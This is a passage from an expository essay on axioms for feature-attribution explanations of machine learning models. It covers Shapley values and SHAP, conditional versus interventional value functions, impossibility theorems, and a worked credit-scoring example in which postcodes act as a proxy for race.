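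Amgoud and Cooper also work out which explanations remain when we no longer require all the axioms at once. They find five combinations of axioms that each define one kind of counterfactual. In their example, a program suggests taking a friend to the beach on hot days, to the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and to the cinema otherwise. The table gives explanations for the program's suggestion of the mountain on a mild day for a friend who likes climbing.

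| Kind of counterfactual | Defining axioms | Explanation of "mountain" |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | None exists. (For the beach, it would be "hot".) |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | "Mild": at any other temperature, this friend would go elsewhere. |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | "Freezing, and likes climbing": anyone like this goes to the cinema. |
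| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | "Likes reading": no reader ever goes to the mountain. |
| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | "Freezing": this friend would go to the cinema, though a skier would not. |

Only global and credulous sufficient reasons exist for every case. Nearly all the methods that Amgoud and Cooper reviewed produce the credulous kind, which gives the weakest guarantee. They think people would prefer necessary reasons where these exist, because such reasons are shorter. They infer this from research on explanations in general and did not test it on users.

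### Two ways to leave a feature out

Shapley's four axioms don't conflict, since the Shapley value satisfies all of them, and they determine exactly one division of the payoff in every game. But to treat a prediction as a game, we must first decide what the model would predict without some of its features. Researchers mostly use one of two value functions for this. In both formulas, $X$ is a randomly chosen person, $x$ is the person whose prediction we are explaining, $E$ is an average, and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$.

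$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - E[f(X)]$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] - E[f(X)]$$

The conditional value function averages the predictions for people who share Dana's values for the features in $S$. The interventional one takes people at random, replaces their values for those features with Dana's, and averages the resulting predictions.

Interventional and conditional values can disagree about a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a model gives 100 points to people with a high income and 0 to everyone else, and half the population has a high income. Dana's brand of phone is owned by 80% of people with a high income and 20% of the others. Dana has a high income and owns the phone, so she scores 100, which is 50 above average. Changing a random person's phone brand to Dana's doesn't change their score, so the interventional value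 of the phone is 0. But 80% of the people who own the phone have a high income, so their average score is 80 and the conditional value of the phone is 30.

| Value function | Income alone | Phone alone | Both | Attribution to income | Attribution to phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 50 | 30 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Interventional | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy all four axioms. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes $v$, but under the conditional function the phone changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) consider this mismatch a serious flaw in the usual defence of Shapley values. The theorem is about $v$, but people find the axioms appealing because they read them as conditions on the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression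 to data on 442 patients. Seven of the ten features had no effect on the model's output, but the conditional function still gave them non-zero attributions.

The other objection, that the conditional function breaks linearity, is weaker. In the example, one model squares $y$ and another returns $x$, and each model is explained as a game with a single player. The feature $y$ then gets 22.5 from the first model, nothing from the second, and 13.25 from their sum. If both features take part in every game, however, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model, 2 from the second, and 13.25 from their sum, as linearity requires.

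The conditional function has a worse problem with detailed records. Suppose nobody else on file shares Dana's exact income, exact credit history, or phone serial number. Any one of these facts identifies her, so the function assigns every non-empty set of features the full 60 points of her original score, and the Shapley value gives each feature 20. This is the equal division that the null-player axiom seemed to exclude. We can avoid it by treating applicants with similar incomes as a match, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions depend on how similar the incomes have to be, and they know of no good way to decide that.

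The interventional function avoids this difficulty but requires running the model on people who could not exist. Suppose a file lists a loan's size, its interest rate, and the yearly interest, which is the product of the two. Putting Dana's loan size and rate into a stranger's file while keeping the stranger's yearly interest creates an impossible file. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the training data included no such case, so the model's output may be arbitrary, yet it affects Dana's explanation.

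If the features are statistically independent, the two functions agree. Otherwise someone has to choose between them, and experts disagree about which to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional function for almost every use, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for managing risk. The interventional function suits an engineer who wants to know how the model uses a feature, while the conditional one may suit an auditor looking for a proxy. Shapley's axioms can't settle the choice because they apply only after someone has chosen a function.

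### Singling out one method

Sundararajan and Najmi try to restore uniqueness by stating the axioms for the model itself. Their method, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing features with the values of one fixed baseline case. When features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the model versions of Shapley's four axioms, so they add two more. Affine scale invariance makes the choice of units irrelevant. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the prediction, raising it never lowers that feature's attribution. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all of these axioms.

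But if we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, the only method left is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality requires that when a model uses only the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. At $(5, 1)$, the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ outputs 216, which Integrated Gradients divides into 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the first division "a bit more principled". They also point out that when the case is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, Integrated Gradients tests the model only on dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas Baseline Shapley is likely to use less realistic images that mix black pixels with the original ones. Demand monotonicity and proportionality both sound reasonable, but they lead to different methods, so no method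 can satisfy both along with the other axioms.

In the uniqueness theorem behind SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so the symmetry axiom required by an earlier theorem was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where each feature is almost always 0 but all three equal 1 in the case being explained. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of the output. Adding the features in a fixed order and giving each one whatever it adds also satisfies the three axioms, but it gives the third feature nearly all of the output, because the product is very likely still 0 until that feature is added.

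This fixed-order rule has all three of SHAP's properties, including consistency, because a feature that contributes more in every situation also contributes more in its fixed place in the order. The theorem holds again if symmetry is restored as an axiom. But people who reject symmetry, as Frye and colleagues do, can accept all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties and still have no reason to use SHAP.

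### Counting the same feature twice

After choosing a value function, we still have to decide which features count as players. Kumar and colleagues show why this matters by adding a copy of a feature. In Dana's original example, income (A) was worth 30 points alone, credit history (B) 10 alone, and the two together 60. If we leave out the phone and the lender buys the same credit record from two agencies, every file has a second credit-history field (C) identical to the first.

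Under the conditional value function, C carries exactly the same information as B. So C alone is worth 10, B and C together are still worth 10, and A with either or both of them is worth 60. The subset formula gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(50) + \tfrac{1}{6}(50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(50) \approx 43.3$$

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0) \approx 8.3$$

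Every applicant gets the same prediction as before, but income's share has risen from 40 to 43.3, and credit history's combined share has fallen from 20 to 16.7. This happens because income adds 50 points when some credit history is already there and only 30 when none is. With one credit field, income comes after it in half of the orders. With two, income comes after at least one of them in two-thirds of the orders. If there were nine copies of the credit history, income would get 48 and the copies together would get 12.

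The change comes entirely from the 20-point bonus for having both a good income and a clean record. If the model only added 30 points for a good income and 10 for a clean record, income would still get 30 however many copies there were. So the problem affects models in which features interact, which are the ones that most need explaining.

We might want to forbid this with a new axiom that copying a feature must not change the other features' attributions. This seems at least as plausible as additivity. But the four axioms already fix the attributions with and without the copy, and the two sets differ, so anyone who adopts the new axiom must give up one of the old ones or change the value function.

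Frye and colleagues would give up symmetry. If we know that C is derived from B, we can consider only the orders in which B comes before C, and C then gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues write that this also restores the original attributions of the other two features, but that depends on how we weight the three remaining orders. If they count equally, income still gets 43.3. It gets its original 40 only if the order that starts with income has as much weight as the other two orders combined.

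Switching to the interventional function creates a different problem. B gets all 20 points if the model reads only B, and C gets them all if the model reads only C. The two models give the same output for every real applicant, because B and C never differ. Their explanations differ only because the models would treat impossible applicants, in which B and C differ, differently.

### Ranking correlated features

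Exact copies are rare, but near-duplicate features, such as the perimeter and area of a tumour cell, are common. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study what happens to such features when a developer retrains a model with a different random seed. They rank features by overall importance, for example by the average size of their SHAP values, and consider three conditions.

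- Faithful: if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce a model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. For example, if perimeter and area are correlated, a complete ranking must place one above the other, say perimeter above area, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model relies more on area, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

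Under the definition above, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, since a tie matches neither model. Allowing ties helps only if "faithful" means the ranking never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues also concede that it is trivial to prove one fixed ranking can't match models that disagree. The interesting question is whether retrained models disagree about correlated features.

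They argue that this is unavoidable if two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two in any model gives a second model that predicts equally well but relies on them in the opposite way, and a training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either. The argument doesn't apply to a procedure that always produces the same model. To see how common this is, they trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed by more than a tenth of the models.

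Few real features are exactly interchangeable, and a difference between them can settle their order. In simulations with correlations up to 0.7, a difference of about 15% between the two features' true effects was enough. At a correlation of 0.99, the order remained close to random even for the largest difference tested. The evidence is less clear between these correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, with the same moderate difference in effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one simulation and never in another.

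Their remedy is to train about 25 models, average each feature's importance over all of them, and report two features as tied if their averages are too close to separate. This means no longer ranking features within a correlated group. Little is lost if we want to know which features matter in the data, because that ranking was mostly chance. But a hospital uses one model, and if that model relies on area, a tie between area and perimeter misdescribes it. For debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning that they may change after retraining. The averages can also take many models to settle. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order still flipped about 30% of the time with 25 models.

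### One set of axioms or several?

These results count against the claim that a single set of axioms governs all explanations, but none of them shows that any particular axiom is false. A defender of axioms can give up the single set and keep a different one for each purpose. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, support this position by distinguishing several things people mean when they call a feature irrelevant. They think each meaning suits a different question, so they don't look for one correct definition.

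Whether the brand of Dana's phone is relevant depends on what we want to explain. Her lender's model doesn't use the brand, so the brand is irrelevant to what the model computes. If people who own that brand repay their loans more often, it is relevant to predicting repayment from the phone alone, though it may not be once we know a person's income. And if giving people the phone wouldn't affect whether they repay, the brand is causally irrelevant. On this view, attributions of 15 and 0 to the phone are estimates of different quantities, and the five kinds of counterfactual aren't rivals either. Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values and recommend designing explanation methods for specific uses.

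This answer works well when a conflict comes from mixing purposes, as with feasibility and novelty. It helps less when one person wants two incompatible things for the same purpose. The applicant with neither a mortgage nor a car loan wants to receive advice and wants it guaranteed to work. A regulator may want a ranking that is true of the lender's model and will still hold after the next retraining. Each has to give up one condition, and they can't use plausibility to choose which, because both conditions sound right.

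A purpose can also be too vague to settle the matter. If Dana asks how much her credit history contributed to her score, we may know why she asks and still not know whether a second copy of that history counts as another player.

If different uses of explanations have different sets of axioms, an axiom that applies only to debugging is closer to an engineering specification than to a general truth about explanation. Its author therefore has to show that meeting it helps people debug. An intuition about explanations in general is poor evidence of that, because the person who had it may not have been thinking about debugging.

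## Do plausible axioms have implausible consequences?

People can agree with an axiom when they read it and change their minds when they see what follows from it. Some people who endorsed Savage's sure-thing principle gave it up after learning that their own choices violated it. Critics of the Shapley value have similarly tested its axioms by working out what they imply for models small enough for anyone to understand. Several of the results look wrong, but it is harder to tell whether the fault lies with an axiom, the value function, or how people read the numbers.

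### Additivity and interactions

The game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein wrote in *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) that additivity is "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Kumar and colleagues, who quote them, add that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning. The sum does have a clear meaning when a lender adds two scores, or when a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees. But additivity also affects the attributions for a single model that isn't being added to another.

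For example, symmetry alone doesn't cover income and credit history in Dana's original score, because they were worth 30 and 10 points alone. But additivity lets us treat their 20-point bonus as a separate game in which the two are interchangeable. Additivity therefore turns a modest requirement about interchangeable features into a rule that splits every interaction equally, however much the features differ otherwise. We could instead divide Dana's 60 points in proportion to what each feature is worth alone, which gives income 45 and credit history 15. This division respects completeness, symmetry and the null-player axiom, and gives more weight to solo contributions, as d'Eon and Larson's participants did. The proportional rule can't divide anything when no feature is worth anything alone, but in Dana's case only additivity excludes it.

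Kumar and colleagues also give a good reason to keep additivity. Suppose a model is a weighted sum of independent features, with weight $\beta_i$ on feature $i$. The Shapley value is then

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - E[X_i]),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what most people would expect. Without additivity, we could share the total equally among all the features that make any difference. If one feature put an applicant 20 points above average and another added 2, each would get 11, and the attributions would tell us almost nothing about the model.

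However, this argument is based on models that are sums. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each of which averages 0, and predicts 10 for the values 1 and 10. If we know only the first value, the average prediction is 1 × 0 = 0, and if we know only the second, it is 10 × 0 = 0. Neither value alone moves the average prediction from 0, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 5. With $d$ such features, each gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. For these products, the Shapley value is as uninformative as equal shares would be for a sum.

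Giving up additivity would not change the answer for the product, which Kumar and colleagues discuss as a problem with additivity. The two features are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and completeness already require 5 each. The value function had already removed the information about their sizes by replacing each unknown feature with its average of 0.

Whether it is wrong to give each feature 5 depends on the question. Replacing either value with its average would lower the prediction to 0, so in that sense they are equally important. But adding 1 to the first value raises the prediction from 10 to 20, while adding 1 to the second raises it only to 11. The split also depends heavily on the averages. If both features averaged 1 instead of 0, the first would get 0 and the second 9, although raising the first from 1 to 2 would still double the prediction.

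### Completeness and the effect of a change

The earlier one-feature model, $2 - (x-1)^2$, doesn't involve additivity or symmetry. Its average output is 0, so completeness makes the attribution equal to the output for everyone, including the person at $x = 1$.

| $x$ | Output | Attribution | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | Raises the output |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | Raises the output |
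| 1 | 2 | +2 | Lowers the output |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | Lowers the output |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | Lowers the output |

People at 0 and 2 get the same attribution from the same model, but one of them should increase $x$ and the other should decrease it. The attribution correctly measures how far each person is above or below the average, but they can't tell from it which way to move.

Kumar and colleagues point out that using a different baseline, such as a person who got the result the reader wants, doesn't solve this when there are several features. The effect of changing only one feature to match that person is just one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages.

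### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP. Completeness has its normal meaning here, with a baseline that can be one case or a whole population. Their version of linearity concerns models that are sums of one-feature terms, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \ldots + f_d(x_d)$. In such a model, each feature must get the attribution that it would get if its own term were the whole model. Completeness then fixes the number:

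$$\Phi_j(f, x) = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$$

The conditional value function can break this version of linearity. In the earlier example, it gave 15 points to a phone brand whose term in the model was zero. The theorem therefore applies to SHAP with the interventional function, and with the conditional function if the features are independent.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a statistical test. The reader wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved a little from its present value, and has two possibilities in mind, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. A test $h$ is any rule that takes the attributions and returns the probability of concluding "falls". Specificity is the probability of correctly concluding "rises" for whichever rising model the test handles worst, and sensitivity is the probability of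 correctly concluding "falls" for whichever falling model it handles worst:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ rises}}\,\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \text{ falls}}\,h(\Phi(f))$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin scores 1/2 on both. Someone who always answers "falls" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. For anyone who guesses, the two numbers add up to exactly 1, and the theorem is that no reader of complete and linear attributions can guarantee more:

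$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) + \mathrm{Sens}(h) \le 1$$

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take values on both sides of its present value, and some of the baseline population lies outside the small range the reader is asking about. A single training example outside that range can be enough. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the case and consist of a couple of linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

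The proof works by finding models that share an attribution but behave differently near the case. Suppose another lender scores Dana on her income alone. She earns $50,000 and scores 560. A fifth of the lender's applicants earn within $5,000 of her, spread evenly over that range. Across the range, the score either rises steadily from 555 to 565 or falls steadily from 565 to 555, so it averages 560 either way. The lender can score everyone else however it likes.

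| Score near $50,000 | Average score of everyone else | Overall average | Dana's attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with income | 485 | 500 | +60 |
| Falls with income | 485 | 500 | +60 |
| Rises with income | 635 | 620 | −60 |
| Falls with income | 635 | 620 | −60 |

Suppose Dana sees +60 and concludes with probability $p$ that her score would fall if she earned more. Both models with +60 show her the same number, so $p is the same for both. Her specificity is then at most $1 - p$ and her sensitivity at most $p$, so they add up to at most 1. More features don't help her, because the lender could use a model in which their terms are all zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, a rich enough class of models contains one with both.

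The table also shows that the problem comes from completeness, which ties Dana's attribution to the average score. That average depends mostly on people who earn much more or much less than she does, and how the model treats them doesn't affect what would happen if she got a small raise.

Plain gradients answer that question better. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that barely affects the output from one that clearly does, while complete and linear methods still can't do better than guessing. This is a problem for the usual case for axioms, because Sundararajan and colleagues rejected plain gradients for giving zero in their flat-topped example. Zero is the right answer there if we want to know what a small change in $x$ would do.

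### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee in the worst case, so it doesn't imply that they mislead people half the time. A reader who does well on most of the models that developers actually build could still fail on the worst one. The theorem also doesn't apply to simple classes of models. If Dana knows that a model is linear, she can divide her attribution for income by the difference between her income and the average to get the exact weight. If the lender promises that the score never falls as income rises, she can rule out models where it does, but then she has her answer without any attribution. Knowing only that the score never changes very steeply isn't enough, because the proof still works under such a limit, as Bilodeau and colleagues note.

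They also give an average-case result for one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. The case being explained is at $x = 1$, and $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline. For between a quarter and a half of these models, the attribution is positive where the output is falling or negative where it is rising. These models are far too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the problem also arises outside contrived neural networks.

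In an experiment with real data, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in bacteria, and abalone ages) and three were sets of small images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they used attributions to answer two questions about moving a feature by up to a tenth of its range. One was whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would, which matters to a refused applicant deciding what to change. The other was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They could check every answer by running the network on altered copies of the case.

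SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline affected Integrated Gradients, but nobody could have known in advance which baseline to choose without further knowledge. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the case being explained sometimes did much better than guessing: gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case. No method did much better than guessing on the images.

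The results for tabular data count more heavily against the axioms than the results for images. In the image experiments, each pixel was a feature, and people rarely need to know what would happen if one pixel changed. The software also estimated SHAP values by blocking out groups of pixels, so poor results on images may come from the estimate rather than the axioms. Each tabular dataset had few enough features for a fairly careful estimate, and the tabular experiments tested questions that people do ask.

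Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model many times to find out. Their example is checking whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than the feature does. For one feature, their formula gives a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, it takes about 20,000 runs. This approach needs no axioms about credit, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and the results answer only the specific question chosen beforehand.

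### Features that matter and get zero

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values for a different reason. Their simplest example is a classifier with two yes-or-no features. We can think of it as a lender that sorts applicants into numbered classes by whether they have a guarantor and whether they have a job.

| Guarantor | Job | Class |
|---|---|---|
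| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 4 |
| No | No | 0 |

An applicant with both a job and a guarantor is in class 3. The guarantor alone determines this, because everyone with a guarantor is in class 3 and nobody else is. Yet the guarantor's Shapley value is 0. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average class is 2.5. Learning that the applicant has a guarantor raises the average from 2.5 to 3 if we learn it first, but lowers it from 3.5 to 3 if we already know about the job, so the two changes cancel. The job's Shapley value is 0.5, because learning about the job first raises the average by 1 and learning about it second changes nothing.

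*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports the same result for a small decision tree that predicts a quantity, so the objection that averaging class numbers makes no sense if they are only labels does not apply. The tree returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and otherwise −1/2 or 3/2 depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first feature's SHAP score is 0 and the second's is 1/4.

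The null-player axiom still holds in both examples. The job isn't a null player, because it makes a difference to applicants without a guarantor. People who accept the axiom may not notice this, because "a feature with no influence gets zero" sounds like a statement about a particular applicant. But the axiom covers only features that never change the value of any subset, including subsets that leave out most of what we know about her.

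In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, the same two researchers checked how common such cases are across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each with 16 possible inputs. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any fact from it would lose the guarantee.

| Result | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
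|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger value than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest value of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

"Larger" here means larger in absolute value. The percentages of functions are high partly because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The most misleading results are rare among individual cases, but a one-in-ten chance of ranking an irrelevant feature above a relevant one is still high for a method that people use to rank features.

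Huang and Marques-Silva then looked at two published decision trees, one that classifies patients by their symptoms and one that judges whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 possible cases for the patients (19.7%) and in 82 of 486 for the fruit (about 17%). For one patient over the age of five, age together with either a rural home or the absence of vomiting was enough to determine the prediction. The rural home and the absence of vomiting scored about 0.045 each, while the absence of petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, scored −0.143 although it was irrelevant. These figures count every possible combination of symptoms once, so they don't measure how often the problem would affect actual patients.

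### Whose standard of relevance?

These results count against Shapley values only if attributions should measure relevance as Huang and Marques-Silva define it. They argue that the definition has a long history in logic, that explanations should contain nothing superfluous, and that irrelevant features never appear in the minimal sets of features whose changes would alter a prediction. The last point follows from the definition, so it adds no independent support. A feature belongs to some minimal set that guarantees a prediction exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose changes could overturn it.

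The requirement that irrelevant features, and only those, get zero seems right for the applicant with a guarantor. She would be in the same class with or without the job, so she has no reason to care about it. But a zero for the job would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the lender takes employment into account, since the lender does use it for other applicants. The requirement also treats relevance as all or nothing. A fact counts as relevant whether it guarantees the prediction alone or only helps to guarantee it in combination with many others. The requirement is itself a plausible axiom, and its supporters have to defend it in the same way as any other.

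Létoffé and colleagues show that this requirement doesn't conflict with Shapley's axioms. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with one that assigns a set of features 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The guarantor alone is then worth 1, the job alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1, so the formula gives the guarantor 1 and the job 0. They prove that under this value function a feature gets 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

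After the repair, the attributions no longer add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so completeness holds for the new game but not in the sense most users have in mind. They are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed a score up or down. For numerical predictions, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. The attributions are also hard to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently.

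Létoffé and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation. It applies the existing SHAP software to a yes-or-no output, whether the prediction is the same as in the case being explained, instead of to the model's own output. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and this version never did. It isn't guaranteed to avoid such errors, however, because the ordinary value function can produce misleading scores even for yes-or-no outputs.

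The repair shows that Shapley's axioms don't by themselves imply that a decisive feature can get zero, since that result also depends on the usual value function. But the axioms don't rule it out either, so a developer can satisfy all four and still give the guarantor 0.

### Misread attributions and advertised axioms

A defender of SHAP can say that these examples reveal no error in the method. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, and it did so correctly for the parabola, for Dana's income and for the guarantor. On this view, the mistake was to treat the results as advice about what to change or as a test of which facts settled the decision, since Shapley's axioms cover neither use. The remedy would be better instructions, and it would be unfair to reject an axiom because people expect something else from it.

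This defence is correct about the mathematics, but researchers have long promoted the axioms as support for the wider reading. In 2010, for example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko claimed that the axioms make the contributions reflect every effect. Marques-Silva (2026) still quotes that claim to refute it in an invited conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. He holds that rigorous explanation with SHAP as it stands is a myth, although much of the talk is about correcting Shapley values rather than abandoning them.

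Specialists have made the same mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes, and others who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion for a clinical trial had no effect. If people who publish on these methods make this mistake, better instructions may not be enough to prevent it.

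Professional users have trouble too. Kumar and colleagues describe research by Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. They also describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018) at a company where managers declared a model useful because some of its most important features matched their expectations. When other features did not, a data scientist reminded them that models use "a lot of complex math". This suggests that people won't necessarily notice when an attribution conflicts with what a model does, because they may explain the conflict away. However, the fieldwork concerned feature importance in general, so it isn't evidence about Shapley's axioms.

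The defence also weakens the appeal to intuition. If the wider reading is a mistake, then people who accepted the axioms because of it agreed to something the axioms don't say. Stated exactly, the null-player axiom concerns features that never change an average prediction when we reveal them, and completeness concerns the difference between a prediction and an average that may describe nobody. Both requirements are reasonable, and a statistician might want them, but Dana, who wants to know whether a raise would improve her score, has much less reason to find them obvious.

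## Where do plausible axioms fail in credit decisions?

Suppose the lender that scored Dana starts adding 20 points for applicants with postcodes in the west of the city and deducting 20 for those in the east, where Dana lives. Her score falls from 560 to 540, below the 550 needed for approval, so the lender refuses her loan. Three people ask why. Dana wants to know how she could get the loan, the model's developer wants to know whether the model works as designed, and a discrimination auditor wants to know whether it puts people of Dana's race at a disadvantage. An axiom that covers every acceptable explanation has to suit all three.

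### A model that never reads race

Suppose that half of the applicants live in the east, and that Dana's racial group makes up 90% of applicants there and 10% in the west. The lender has race on file, but the model doesn't use it. For simplicity, assume that income and credit history are unrelated to race and postcode, and that the average score is still 500.

Anyone who knows only Dana's race can infer that she probably lives in the east, which lowers her expected score by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points. Knowing her postcode lowers it by 20, and also knowing her race doesn't change it further. Race therefore gets a share under the conditional value function but not under the interventional one.

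| Value function | Income | Credit history | Postcode | Race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +40 | +20 | −20 | 0 | +40 |
| Conditional | +40 | +20 | −12 | −8 | +40 |

Both rows satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. The interventional row is the right one for the developer, who could delete the race column without changing anyone's score. It also fits the usual reading of the null-player axiom as a statement about the model. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) consider axioms about games a poor guide to how explanation methods behave and propose "functional axioms" about the model instead.

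The zero for race could badly mislead the auditor. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of the decision but used postcodes, which are strongly linked to race in a segregated city. In Dana's city, members of her group score 484 on average and everyone else scores 516. An auditor who took the zero to mean that the model treats the groups alike would miss this 32-point gap.

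The null-player axiom holds here, but it is a mistake to read "the model does not use race" as "race makes no difference to who gets a loan". Switching to the conditional value function warns the auditor about the gap between the groups but doesn't measure it. The −8 is race's share after splitting the effect with postcode, and it is much smaller than the gap. Race would also get a negative share if the lender dropped postcodes and Dana's group simply earned less, which an auditor might judge quite differently. In practice, the software may not give even this warning. Kumar and colleagues point out that TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees that they class as conditional, assigns zero to a feature the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about it.

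Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence without dividing up a score. They change the other features just enough that nobody could predict a person's race from them. In Dana's city, this would mean reassigning some postcodes until both groups were equally likely to live in the east. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and see how much accuracy it loses:

$$\text{influence of race} = \text{accuracy on the original data} - \text{accuracy on the altered data}$$

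This keeps whatever a postcode indicates about repayment apart from race, which would be lost if the postcode were deleted. But the measure depends on accuracy, so it can miss the worst kind of proxy. If living in the east has nothing to do with repayment, the postcode rule makes the predictions worse, and breaking its link with race need not lower accuracy. The measured influence could then be close to zero even though the lender is penalizing Dana's group for no reason. The method also describes a whole dataset, not one applicant. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) extends the approach to individuals by re-encoding the data so that the information about race is separate from the rest.

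A dishonest lender creates a different problem. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the impossible files SHAP creates by mixing one person's features with another's, so the explanations make the models look fair. Race is not a null player in such a model, so the null player axiom does not justify an explanation that hides its influence. The problem comes from the interventional value function, which evaluates the model on those impossible files.

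### Reasons that offer no way forward

Dana's attributions add up to +40, as completeness requires, because she scored 40 points above the average applicant. But she wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and she was 10 points short of approval. Kumar and colleagues cite research by the computer scientist Tim Miller on how people explain things to each other, which found that they ask why one thing happened rather than another.

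The lender could instead compare her with applicants who only just passed. The attributions would then add up to a shortfall, but they still might not help her. In the original comparison, income has the largest positive share, so a letter listing the factors that counted against her would leave it out, even though a raise worth 10 points would get her the loan. The only negative share belongs to her postcode, and she would have to move house to change it.

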